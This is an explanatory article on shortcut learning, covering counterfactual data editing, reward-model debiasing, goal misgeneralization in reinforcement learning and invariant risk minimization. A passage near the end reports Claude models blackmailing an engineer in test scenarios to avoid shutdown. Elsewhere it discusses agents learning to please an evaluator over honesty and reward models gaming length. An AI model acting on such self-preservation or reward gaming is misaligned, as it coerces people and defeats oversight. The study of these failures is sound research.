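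Kaushik and colleagues saw this danger and trained classifiers to tell original texts from revised ones. BERT was right on 77.3% of the film reviews, where guessing would give 50%. On the inference pairs, it did at most three points better than calling every pair revised. The film classifiers could have used traces of the editing, but they probably didn't rely mainly on them, because the edits also improved accuracy on Yelp reviews, which nobody had revised. An edit, like the shortening of a widowbird's tail, can change more than its target. Andersson controlled for this by cutting and repairing some tails, which suggests putting the unedited examples through the same process as the edited ones.

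### Generated pictures

Editing photographs by hand would be slow, but image generators can now do much of the work. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use one to find the spurious feature as well as to edit it. Their method starts from a trained classifier:

1. A generator changes a training picture just enough to make the classifier change its answer.
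2. A teacher, who can be a person or another model, compares the two pictures and decides whether the intended feature has really changed.
3. If it has, the new picture gets the new label. If it hasn't, the picture keeps the old label.
4. The classifier trains again with the new pictures, and the process repeats.

Suppose the classifier has to recognize blond hair and relies partly on gender. The generator may get the classifier to answer "not blond" by turning a picture of a blond woman into one of a blond man. The teacher still labels the hair blond, so the picture becomes a conflict example. Nobody has to suspect gender beforehand, but the teacher must recognize blond hair reliably.

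In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Delzer and Bender compared this method, which they had both helped to develop, with four others on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations. It was the most consistently effective. They also found that the validation data contained too few conflict examples for a designer to choose reliably between trained models. Generated pictures don't solve that problem unless the designer also uses them for validation.

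When the designer already suspects the background, a simpler method is to swap it. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a network to separate birds from their surroundings in the Waterbirds pictures. This required marking the birds by hand in only 287 pictures, about 5% of the training data. A second network filled the holes the birds left, and they then pasted each bird onto randomly chosen backgrounds. The classifier trains only on these composites, so it can't use signs of pasting to tell pictures apart.

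In their most informative test, Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 pictures of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the Waterbirds training data. Ordinary training then reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, and methods that reweight or balance existing groups did even worse, since they had no such pictures to emphasize. Background swapping reached 92.2%. The next best method, which also edits backgrounds but needs the exact outline of every bird, reached 79.1%. Qwen3-VL, a current vision-language model, reached 70.6% without any training on the dataset, despite instructions to ignore the background. However, Waterbirds is a favourable case for background swapping because its creators made the pictures by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

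Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, generate new backgrounds instead of reusing old ones. They make four versions of each picture and train the network to represent versions of the same object similarly, which is close to training for counterfactual invariance. The network learns the labels only afterwards, with an objective that emphasizes the group with the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, or 89.6% without the training step that compares versions. The best earlier methods had already reached about 92.4%, so generated backgrounds added almost nothing on that dataset. On MetaShift, another set of photographs with misleading contexts, accuracy rose more clearly, from 78.3% to 81.7%.

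### Answers that look good

Editing is now also used to train *reward models*, which score a language model's answers so that it can learn to give better ones. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one chosen and one rejected. The usual loss is again the logistic loss, and the margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. If the chosen answers also tend to be longer or more neatly formatted, the reward model can lower its loss by giving higher scores for length or format.

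The correlation can be strong. Developers often create pairs by taking the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a small one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that in pairs from two sizes of the Qwen3 model, the chosen answer was longer about 82% of the time. In another dataset it was longer only 55% of the time, so the strength of the correlation depends on where the answers come from.

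Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present a method called Crome that needs no list of spurious features. A language model first lists what makes an answer good, such as being accurate and relevant. It then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these respects, and the better version becomes the chosen one. These edits act on the intended feature, but they can also change the spurious ones, since a clearer answer may be longer too. Crome therefore adds a second kind of pair. It takes two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The loss on a tie is smallest when both scores are equal:

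tie loss = ½ log(1 + e^(−difference)) + ½ log(1 + e^(difference))

Neither answer is any use for the unrelated question, so a reward model that prefers the longer one gets a higher loss.

Moving the answers to another question creates ties without changing the answers' text. Paraphrasing an answer and labeling the two versions equally good is a more obvious method, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content and make the label wrong.

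With the language model Gemma-2-9B as a base, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, reached 82.5%. On a second test, which rewords answers or adds irrelevant text without changing their meaning, Crome did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change. On difficult chat questions, however, RRM did better in three of six comparisons. All the versions of Crome with ties were more robust than one with only the improved and worsened answers, as we would expect if those edits also changed features such as length.

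Later methods target the edits at a particular reward model's errors. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for features that a reward model overvalues, then has a language model write them into rejected answers. A judge keeps a pair only if the chosen answer is still better and lacks the feature. This left 528 to 811 pairs for each of three reward models. The approach resembles Bender and colleagues' method for images, and it too can correct only the biases that its search finds.

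*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited answers to decide how much weight each training pair gets, but doesn't train on the edited answers. Simple rules change the formatting, tone or wordiness of the chosen answer, and the program measures how much this changes the margin. Pairs whose margin changes a lot get less weight in training, but never less than a tenth of the normal weight. On the hard part of the RM-Bench test, where the style of the answers is misleading, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a small reward model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for a larger one. Guessing would give 50%, so style no longer misled the small model on balance, but the model still did no better than chance on these pairs.

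When Liu and colleagues measured each pair's sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, worse than with no correction. The reward model had not yet developed its shortcuts, so the early measurements gave low weight to the wrong pairs. The rules can also remove useful content or leave some of the style in place, and the method never edits the rejected answers.

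A designer can also apply invariance to the language model itself. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic information, such as a user's background, and adjusts the rewards in reinforcement learning so that both prompts in a pair receive the same average reward. This reduced the bias without lowering answer quality. But demographic information sometimes changes what a correct answer must contain, so each pair needed a label for whether it did, based on a policy that experts in the field helped write.

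## Varying the environments in which an agent is trained

Counterfactual edits add conflict examples to an existing dataset. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from its own attempts at a task, so designers can instead vary the situations it encounters. A little variation is sometimes enough to distinguish the intended goal from an unintended one, but training may still produce the unintended goal if situations where the two call for different behavior are too rare.

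### Rewards, policies and proxy goals

The program that learns is called an *agent*. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a *reward*, which is a number and is often zero. Its *policy* determines how likely it is to take each action in each situation. Training tries to maximize the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting slightly less:

return = reward 1 + γ × reward 2 + γ² × reward 3 + …

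Here γ is a number just below 1. Suppose γ is 0.999 and the only reward is 1, for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. An agent that reaches the cheese in 20 steps has a return of 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. Training makes actions more likely if they led to higher returns, so it can only reinforce behaviour that the agent has tried.

A *proxy goal* is one whose pursuit earns nearly full reward in training but leads to different behaviour from the intended goal elsewhere. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent is still competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal there. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) states that the network need not contain any representation of the goal.

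Many agents train in games whose levels a program generates at random. In *domain randomization*, the levels come from a fixed distribution throughout training, and the agent learns to maximize its average return over them. This is analogous to empirical risk minimization, with levels in place of examples.

### Moving the coin

The game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end comes from an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. After training, Langosco and colleagues tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this result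 to explain goal misgeneralization.

CoinRun's creators designed it to test whether agents can cope with new levels, so its levels already varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past it much less often, and more randomization helped further. In the 2% version, an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 0.2 points out of 10 on average, so even a small difference in reward was enough to change the agents' behavior.

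Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, since an agent can touch the coin by accident. Even the agents that had only seen coins at the end missed fewer than this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and found that the coin had almost no influence, since making it invisible hardly changed their agent's reward.

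Shah and colleagues also tried a milder kind of variation. When they placed the training coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues found that more variation was necessary in a maze. Their agents, trained to find cheese in the upper right corner, went there even when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers then placed the cheese at random in a region around the corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be because an agent can go to the corner first and look for the cheese from there, which takes only a few extra steps when the cheese is nearby.

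A proxy goal can also be a means to the intended one. In a third game, agents got a reward for each chest they opened, and opening one used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned this goal because keys offer more frequent feedback than chests.

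### Longer episodes

An agent's own actions affect which situations it meets, so a designer can sometimes separate two goals by letting the agent act for longer. Shah and colleagues showed this in a small grid world containing apples, shields and monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is therefore to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

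One agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step episodes. Its behaviour was partway between pursuing the intended goal and always preferring shields.

The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received points for apples and never for shields. But a strong preference for shields barely reduced its reward while there were monsters around. An agent trained in 100-step episodes did encounter situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained in 200-step episodes. Shah and colleagues did not have to add a new kind of level or change the reward.

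In another of their grid worlds, the agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first it was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled enough, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. The goals of chopping quickly and earning the most reward over time diverged only because the agent had become more skilled, and it had to learn the difference from the damage it caused.

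### How rare the informative levels can be

Apart from zero, 2% was the smallest share of random coins that Langosco and colleagues tried. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied what happens with smaller shares, both mathematically and in experiments. They divide levels into two kinds:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal.
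- A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount C.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing when the proxy goal is to reach the corner, because the shortest way to the corner is also the shortest way to the cheese. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing. The definition uses the phrase "some policy" because one agent might happen to run over the cheese on its way to the corner while another takes an equally short route and misses it. Distinguishing levels are the reinforcement learning equivalent of conflict examples.

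Real training stops before it finds the very best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent this with a tolerance, ε, and assume that training could produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem is about training that maximizes the average:

**Theorem 1.** If the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, training can produce a policy that in deployment is optimal for the proxy goal but suboptimal for the intended goal.

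The shortfall is more than C times the share of distinguishing levels in deployment. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most the share of distinguishing levels, which is within the tolerance.

For example, suppose that every maze is solvable, reaching the cheese gives a return of 1 and missing it gives 0. A cheese-seeker always finds the cheese, while a corner-seeker finds it only when it is in the corner:

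| Distinguishing levels in training | Cheese-seeker's average return | Corner-seeker's average return | Corner-seeker's return with the cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, training could produce the corner-seeker in the first two rows but not in the third. Even when 5% of the training levels are distinguishing levels, however, training could produce an agent that misses the cheese in 40% of them, since its average return would be 0.98.

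The theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible. Whether it happens depends on which of the acceptable policies the training method tends to find, which the theorem does not address. The earlier criterion for selection is met if even one distinguishing level changes the average. Theorem 1 concerns whether that change is large enough to have an effect before training stops.

### Minimax regret

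Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose judging a policy by its worst level instead of its average. They measure performance by *regret*:

regret = best possible return in the level − the policy's expected return in that level

If the shortest route to the cheese takes 20 steps and γ is 0.999, the best possible return is 0.98. An agent that takes 60 steps gets 0.94, so its regret is about 0.04. An agent that never reaches the cheese has a regret of 0.98. If walls block every route to the cheese, no policy can get a reward, so every policy has zero regret.

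*Minimax regret* means choosing the policy with the lowest maximum regret across levels. We can think of it as a game between the agent and an *adversary*, a second program that picks levels to make the agent's regret high.

**Theorem 2.** If a policy's highest regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return is within ε of the best possible on every distribution of levels from the same space.

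This holds because the policy in the theorem has access to the whole level. An ideal policy could therefore perform optimally in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so in any mixture of levels.

In the example, the corner-seeker has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the theorem rules it out even if such mazes make up a millionth of the original training distribution. The theorem also rules out a policy that fails in only one such maze. No practical method can guarantee that it will rule out all such policies in a large space of levels, so the theorem describes a target for training methods.

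An adversary that looked for levels with a low return would not work as well, because it could choose impossible ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in their cheese-in-the-corner task. In most of their training runs, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's collection, compared with about 18% of the randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner. The agents performed badly even in ordinary mazes.

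### Experiments in mazes

Researchers trained agents against this kind of adversary before using the method to separate goals. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Dennis and colleagues formalized the approach in 2020 as *unsupervised environment design*. In their version, an adversary builds levels for two agents, and the difference between the agents' returns is an estimate of regret.

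Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with two newer methods. In prioritized level replay, the adversary draws levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores the levels with the highest regret for the agent to train on. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels and keeps the changed versions that have high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could add walls or move the agent's starting point, but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

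There were three tasks, all of them based on games from Langosco and colleagues. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and tests used almost only distinguishing levels. These are the approximate shares that domain randomization needed to produce the intended behaviour:

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | 10% |
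| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and pursued the proxy goal in levels that distinguished it from the intended one, so they had not failed to learn. They also can't have succeeded in training by memorizing exceptions, because each batch of levels was newly generated. They were more like the simple classifier in its first 90 steps, when conflict examples had not yet influenced the weights enough.

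If so, longer training should help, since it reduces the tolerance in Theorem 1. In Cheese on a Dish, it helped slightly. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gradually stopped producing dish-seekers as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, domain randomization still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the adversarial methods did after 200 million.

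The strength of the proxy's signal mattered too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had given the agent six copies of the map showing the dish and only one of the map showing the cheese. With a single copy of each, all the methods were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to fail, just as doubling the size of the colour feature made the simple classifier rely on colour. A threshold of 1% or 10% therefore depends on the task and on how the agent perceives it.

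The adversary usually chose distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the training distribution, because agents that ignored the cheese had high regret in them. The training distribution could therefore contain fewer of these levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every adversarial method produced the intended behaviour when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization failed at that share. When ACCEL had access to the exact regret, it was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

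When an otherwise successful agent was tested with the cheese in each possible position of a single maze, it still did badly in some positions. The adversarial methods also took about twice as long to run for the same number of training steps, because estimating regret requires extra attempts at each level.

Both methods failed when there were no distinguishing levels at the start, because neither could create them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL to move the cheese, it worked even without any such levels at the start. This resembles adding edited examples to a dataset, except that ACCEL selects edits by their effect on the agent's regret.

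### When regret estimates are wrong

Exact regret is available only when someone can compute the best possible return, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did by finding the shortest routes in their mazes. A more widely applicable estimate is

estimated regret = highest return ever achieved in the level − current average return in the level

Estimating regret from the best return achieved so far can fail badly when an agent has learned a proxy goal. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 2.9, but no attempt has scored more than 1.5. If the current policy averages 1.4, its true regret is 1.5, but the estimate is only 0.1. The adversary would pass over a level that could teach the agent a lot.

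Something like this happened in Keys and Chests. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, instead of three keys and ten chests, and an agent was unlikely to get a high return in them by chance. With estimated regret, the adversary no longer favoured distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. It also did worse than prioritized level replay, so the ability to change levels seems to have made the estimation errors more harmful. With exact regret, ACCEL succeeded on the same task. Work on better estimates continues, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

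*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness that exact regret also has. Once the agent has reached the lowest possible bound on its regret, the adversary may keep choosing levels where the agent can't improve further. For example, if a maze has cheese behind one of two identical doors, an agent that can't see through them will sometimes open the wrong one, so its regret can't fall to zero. If the adversary always chose such mazes, the agent would stop learning in other mazes, where its regret was lower but avoidable.

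### Levels and rewards that training needs

The method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues has an advantage over label-preserving edits, because the designer does not need to know the proxy goal. But they assume that the agent can be trained on distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them, and that the reward favours the intended goal in those levels.

The first condition may be hard to meet outside a game. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic. She always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange the meetings she wants. An adversary could have found the difference only if its simulator included something like a pandemic. Similarly, ACCEL could find that moving the cheese in the mazes was informative, but only after someone had made the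 cheese movable. This kind of search can find which of the variations allowed by the designer matter, but it gives no guarantee about anything the designer has kept fixed.

The second condition may fail in the cases that distinguish the two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers agents that learn from an evaluator who can make mistakes. If every evaluation in training is correct, honest answers and answers the evaluator would approve earn the same reward, so the agent may learn to give either. Only cases in which the evaluator is wrong would separate them. But in those cases the evaluator rewards the wrong answer, so an adversary that looked for high regret would train the agent to please the evaluator. More varied environments would then make the problem worse, unless the reward in the new cases came from a better source.

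*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) studies language models in environments where this condition fails for some users. One language model answers simulated users, and another supplies the reward by imitating their feedback. Some users give feedback that roughly matches what is good for them, while others reward answers that satisfy short-sighted preferences and harm them later. Earlier safety training reduced the harmful behaviour the models learned in some environments and increased it in others, depending on the environment's design.

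### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent may also bring goals from an earlier stage of training into a new set of environments. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. Brown and Young tested what the agents would pursue using 276 pairs of objects, including shapes and colours that were new to the agents.

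Colours and shapes that were part of the first goal usually remained attractive after the second stage, even when they played no role in it. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the agent learned less about the other feature of the second goal. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which each feature has a value and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises those values until the object is worth a fixed amount.

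In the simplest version, all features learn equally fast. Suppose the fixed amount is 1 and an agent trains first on red crosses, then on black crosses:

| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on red crosses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After further training on black crosses | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

At the start of the second stage, a black cross is already worth 0.5, so training splits only the remaining 0.5 between black and cross. Red keeps its value because no red object appears, so the agent still prefers red to black after this stage. If the agent had trained only on black crosses, black would have reached 0.5.

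Brown and Young's model lets some features learn faster than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. After they fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to account for only a small part of the differences between agents. Each agent had only one random starting point, and all used the same kind of network.

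The second stage contained no red objects, so an agent's preference for red did not affect its reward. To remove that preference, a designer would have to include red objects that the agent should avoid, because training on a new goal is not enough if pursuing the old one never lowers the reward.

### Varied training for language-model agents

Language models also go through several stages of training, and they increasingly act as agents that use software tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the AI company Anthropic on harmful actions by such agents. In fictional test scenarios, some of its Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the reinforcement learning that taught the Claude 4 models to avoid harm had used ordinary chats without tools.

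Kutasov and colleagues varied the standing instructions in these training environments and added descriptions of tools that were no help with the users' requests, which stayed the same. These changes substantially reduced harmful actions in the test scenarios. One explanation is that harmless behaviour had always coincided with the absence of tools in this part of the training, so a model could learn to behave well mainly in chats. Adding unused tools broke that correlation.

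In experiments that trained directly on scenarios like those in the tests, Kutasov and colleagues mostly used example transcripts instead of reinforcement learning. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model refrained from the harmful action only reduced its rate of such actions from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers in the transcripts also discussed the ethical reasons for refraining.

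In another set of transcripts, users rather than the AI faced ethical dilemmas, and the model gave them thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this material worked as well on the test scenarios as about 28 times as much material that resembled those scenarios. It also led to better behaviour in a broader assessment. Training on scenarios resembling the tests had lowered the rate of harmful actions in similar tests but had not reduced misbehaviour on separate measures. Good behaviour in those scenarios is consistent with a general disposition to avoid harm, but also with a narrower one to behave well in situations of that kind.

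Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing a description of how the model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with the same fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents had described different values. The fine-tuning examples evidently fit both sets of values, so the earlier documents determined which set each model adopted.

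## Invariant risk minimization

Unlike the methods described so far, which change the examples or levels that a network trains on, *invariant risk minimization* changes the training objective. It needs data from several *environments*, such as different countries or hospitals, and it penalizes a network for using features whose connection with the label differs between them. The method has worked well when researchers built the environments around a known spurious feature. On other data it has often done no better than ordinary training, and it always depends on the intended feature having a stable connection with the label while the spurious features do not.

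### One classifier for every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% of those in another. A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled photographs learns that grass is good evidence of a cow. But pooling discards a useful clue, which is that the strength of this evidence differs between the countries, whereas a cow's shape should be equally good evidence in both.

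To use this clue, they split the network into two parts. A *representation*, Φ, turns a picture into features, and a classifier, w, turns the features into a score. If the representation includes the grass, the best classifier for the second country relies on grass more than the best one for the first, so no single classifier is best in both. If the representation includes only the animal's shape, the same classifier can be best in both. Training should therefore find a representation for which one classifier is optimal everywhere:

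minimize R¹(w∘Φ) + R²(w∘Φ) + … over Φ and w

on condition that, in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower Rᵉ than w

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. The condition alone is too weak. If the classes are equally common, a representation that outputs zero for every picture satisfies it, because no classifier can then tell the pictures apart. Minimizing the loss rules out this representation.

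The problem has two levels. To check a single representation, we have to find the best classifier for it in each environment, and training would have to repeat this for every representation it considers. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a penalty:

minimize the sum over environments of Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

Φ now outputs the score itself, and w is a number that multiplies the score. Although w stays at 1 throughout training, we can still calculate the slope of each environment's loss with respect to w. If the slope is zero, scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. A negative slope means the scores there are too small in magnitude, and a positive slope means they are too large. The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes nonzero slopes, and with λ = 0 the method is ordinary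 training.

### Coloured MNIST

The standard test uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour also predicted the label, but with a different reliability in each environment:

| Environment | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
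|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 90% | 75% |
| Second training environment | 80% | 75% |
| Test environment | 10% | 75% |

Across the two training environments combined, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%. A model that learns to rely on colour through ordinary training is therefore using the better predictor in its training data.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, simplify the task enough to work it out by hand. Label, shape and colour are each +1 or −1, and the loss is ½(score − label)². This loss is lowest when the score is the average label of the examples that look alike. In the first environment, a colour of +1 goes with a label of +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in 10%, so the best weight for colour is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In the second environment, the best weight for colour is 0.6. The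 best weight for shape is 0.5 in both.

If a classifier uses one feature with weight c, the slope in the penalty is c × (c − best weight in that environment). We can compare the best compromise for colour with the best weight for shape:

| Classifier | Slope, first environment | Slope, second environment | Sum of losses | Sum of squared slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour with weight 0.7 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.0098 |
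| Shape with weight 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Without the penalty, a classifier that uses only colour has a loss of 0.51, compared with 0.75 for one that uses only shape. The penalty adds about 0.01 to the colour classifier's loss for each unit of λ and nothing to the shape classifier's, so shape alone has the lower loss once λ is above about 25. Kamath and colleagues calculate that when a classifier can use both features, the best one without a penalty follows colour whenever the two disagree, and the best one under a strong enough penalty uses only shape.

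Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the actual pictures:

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible use of shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The penalized network came within about six points of one that could not see colour. But as Kamath and colleagues point out, results from the test environment were used to choose which penalized network to report. A random search generated λ and other settings, and the reported network was the one with the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments. A designer who has no test pictures can't choose this way. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random settings and the squared loss, the penalized networks still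 had clearly lower test losses than the ordinary ones. However, the one selected using only the training environments did worse than always giving a score of zero.

Invariant risk minimization changes the loss but not the pictures, so colour and the label remain as correlated as before. Under the average loss, responding to colour does better than responding to shape, so by the earlier criterion training can select for colour over shape. Under the penalized loss, responding to shape does better. This is like changing a population's surroundings so that selection favours a different trait, rather than breeding new combinations of traits.

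The method still needs some conflict examples. Colour's reliability can differ between two environments only if colour predicts the wrong label for some pictures in at least one of them. If every red digit had the same label in both environments, no penalty of this kind could identify colour as the feature to drop.

### Mixed classifiers that escape the penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether some classifiers might satisfy the practical penalty without being invariant. Kamath and colleagues found one by changing the numbers. Suppose that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time everywhere, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% at test. Their classifiers amount to the following weights:

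| Classifier | Shape weight | Colour weight | Loss at 80% | Loss at 75% | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape alone | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Largest possible penalty | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The full condition selects a classifier that uses only shape, but the practical penalty selects one that relies on colour more than an ordinarily trained classifier does. This reliance grows with λ.

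In the first environment, when shape and colour are both +1, the best score is the average label, 0.946, and the classifier gives 0.956, which is slightly too high. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, the average label is 0.385 and the classifier gives 0.294, which is too low. Scaling all the scores up would help with the second kind of example and hurt with the first, and the two effects cancel exactly. In the second environment both errors are larger, but they cancel there too. The penalty measures only the effect of scaling all the scores together, so it is zero for this classifier. The original condition would rule out this solution because it allows any classifier on top of the representation, including one that corrects the two kinds of example separately.

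Adding more environments doesn't help if colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each, because minimizing the penalty still gives the same classifier. But such solutions exist only when shape agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time (or less than about 15%), so the original Coloured MNIST, at 75%, has none.

The damage in this example is also limited. All three classifiers weight shape more heavily, so they give the same answers and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on pictures with these proportions, the penalty no longer gave an advantage, and the penalized networks did about as well at test as the ordinary ones.

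With limited data, chance makes every feature's reliability differ slightly between environments, so no feature is strictly invariant. To imitate this, Kamath and colleagues shifted the reliabilities in three training environments by at most half a percentage point. With a very large λ, the only solution left was to give every picture a score of zero. λ must therefore be large enough to reject colour but small enough to tolerate chance differences in shape.

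### How many environments are enough

Two environments can be enough to reveal a single spurious feature. Real images have many spurious features, and several unstable ones can combine into a feature that looks stable.

Suppose grass and blue sky both go with cows, and let the strength of each be its average value in pictures of cows. In one country grass has a strength of 2 and sky a strength of 1, and in another the values are reversed, so they sum to 3 in both. If the noise is the same everywhere, a classifier that uses the sum is optimal in both countries and satisfies the condition. It would fail in a country where cows usually stood on sand under grey skies. Adding a third country where both strengths are 1 to the training data would show that the sum varies, because it is only 2 there.

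Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version of this. In their model, the label determines the average of some features in the same way everywhere and of others in a way that depends on the environment. The picture is a linear mixture of all of them, and the network is linear too. Apart from degenerate cases:

- If there are more environments than environment-dependent features, the method finds the best classifier that uses only the stable features.
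- If there are as many or fewer, some classifier satisfies the condition, uses environment-dependent features and has a lower loss than the best stable one. The method then prefers it.

In the second case, a classifier that uses no stable features can satisfy the condition and make fewer training errors than the intended classifier. This can happen only when the environment-dependent features predict the label fairly well, which is also when designers worry about them.

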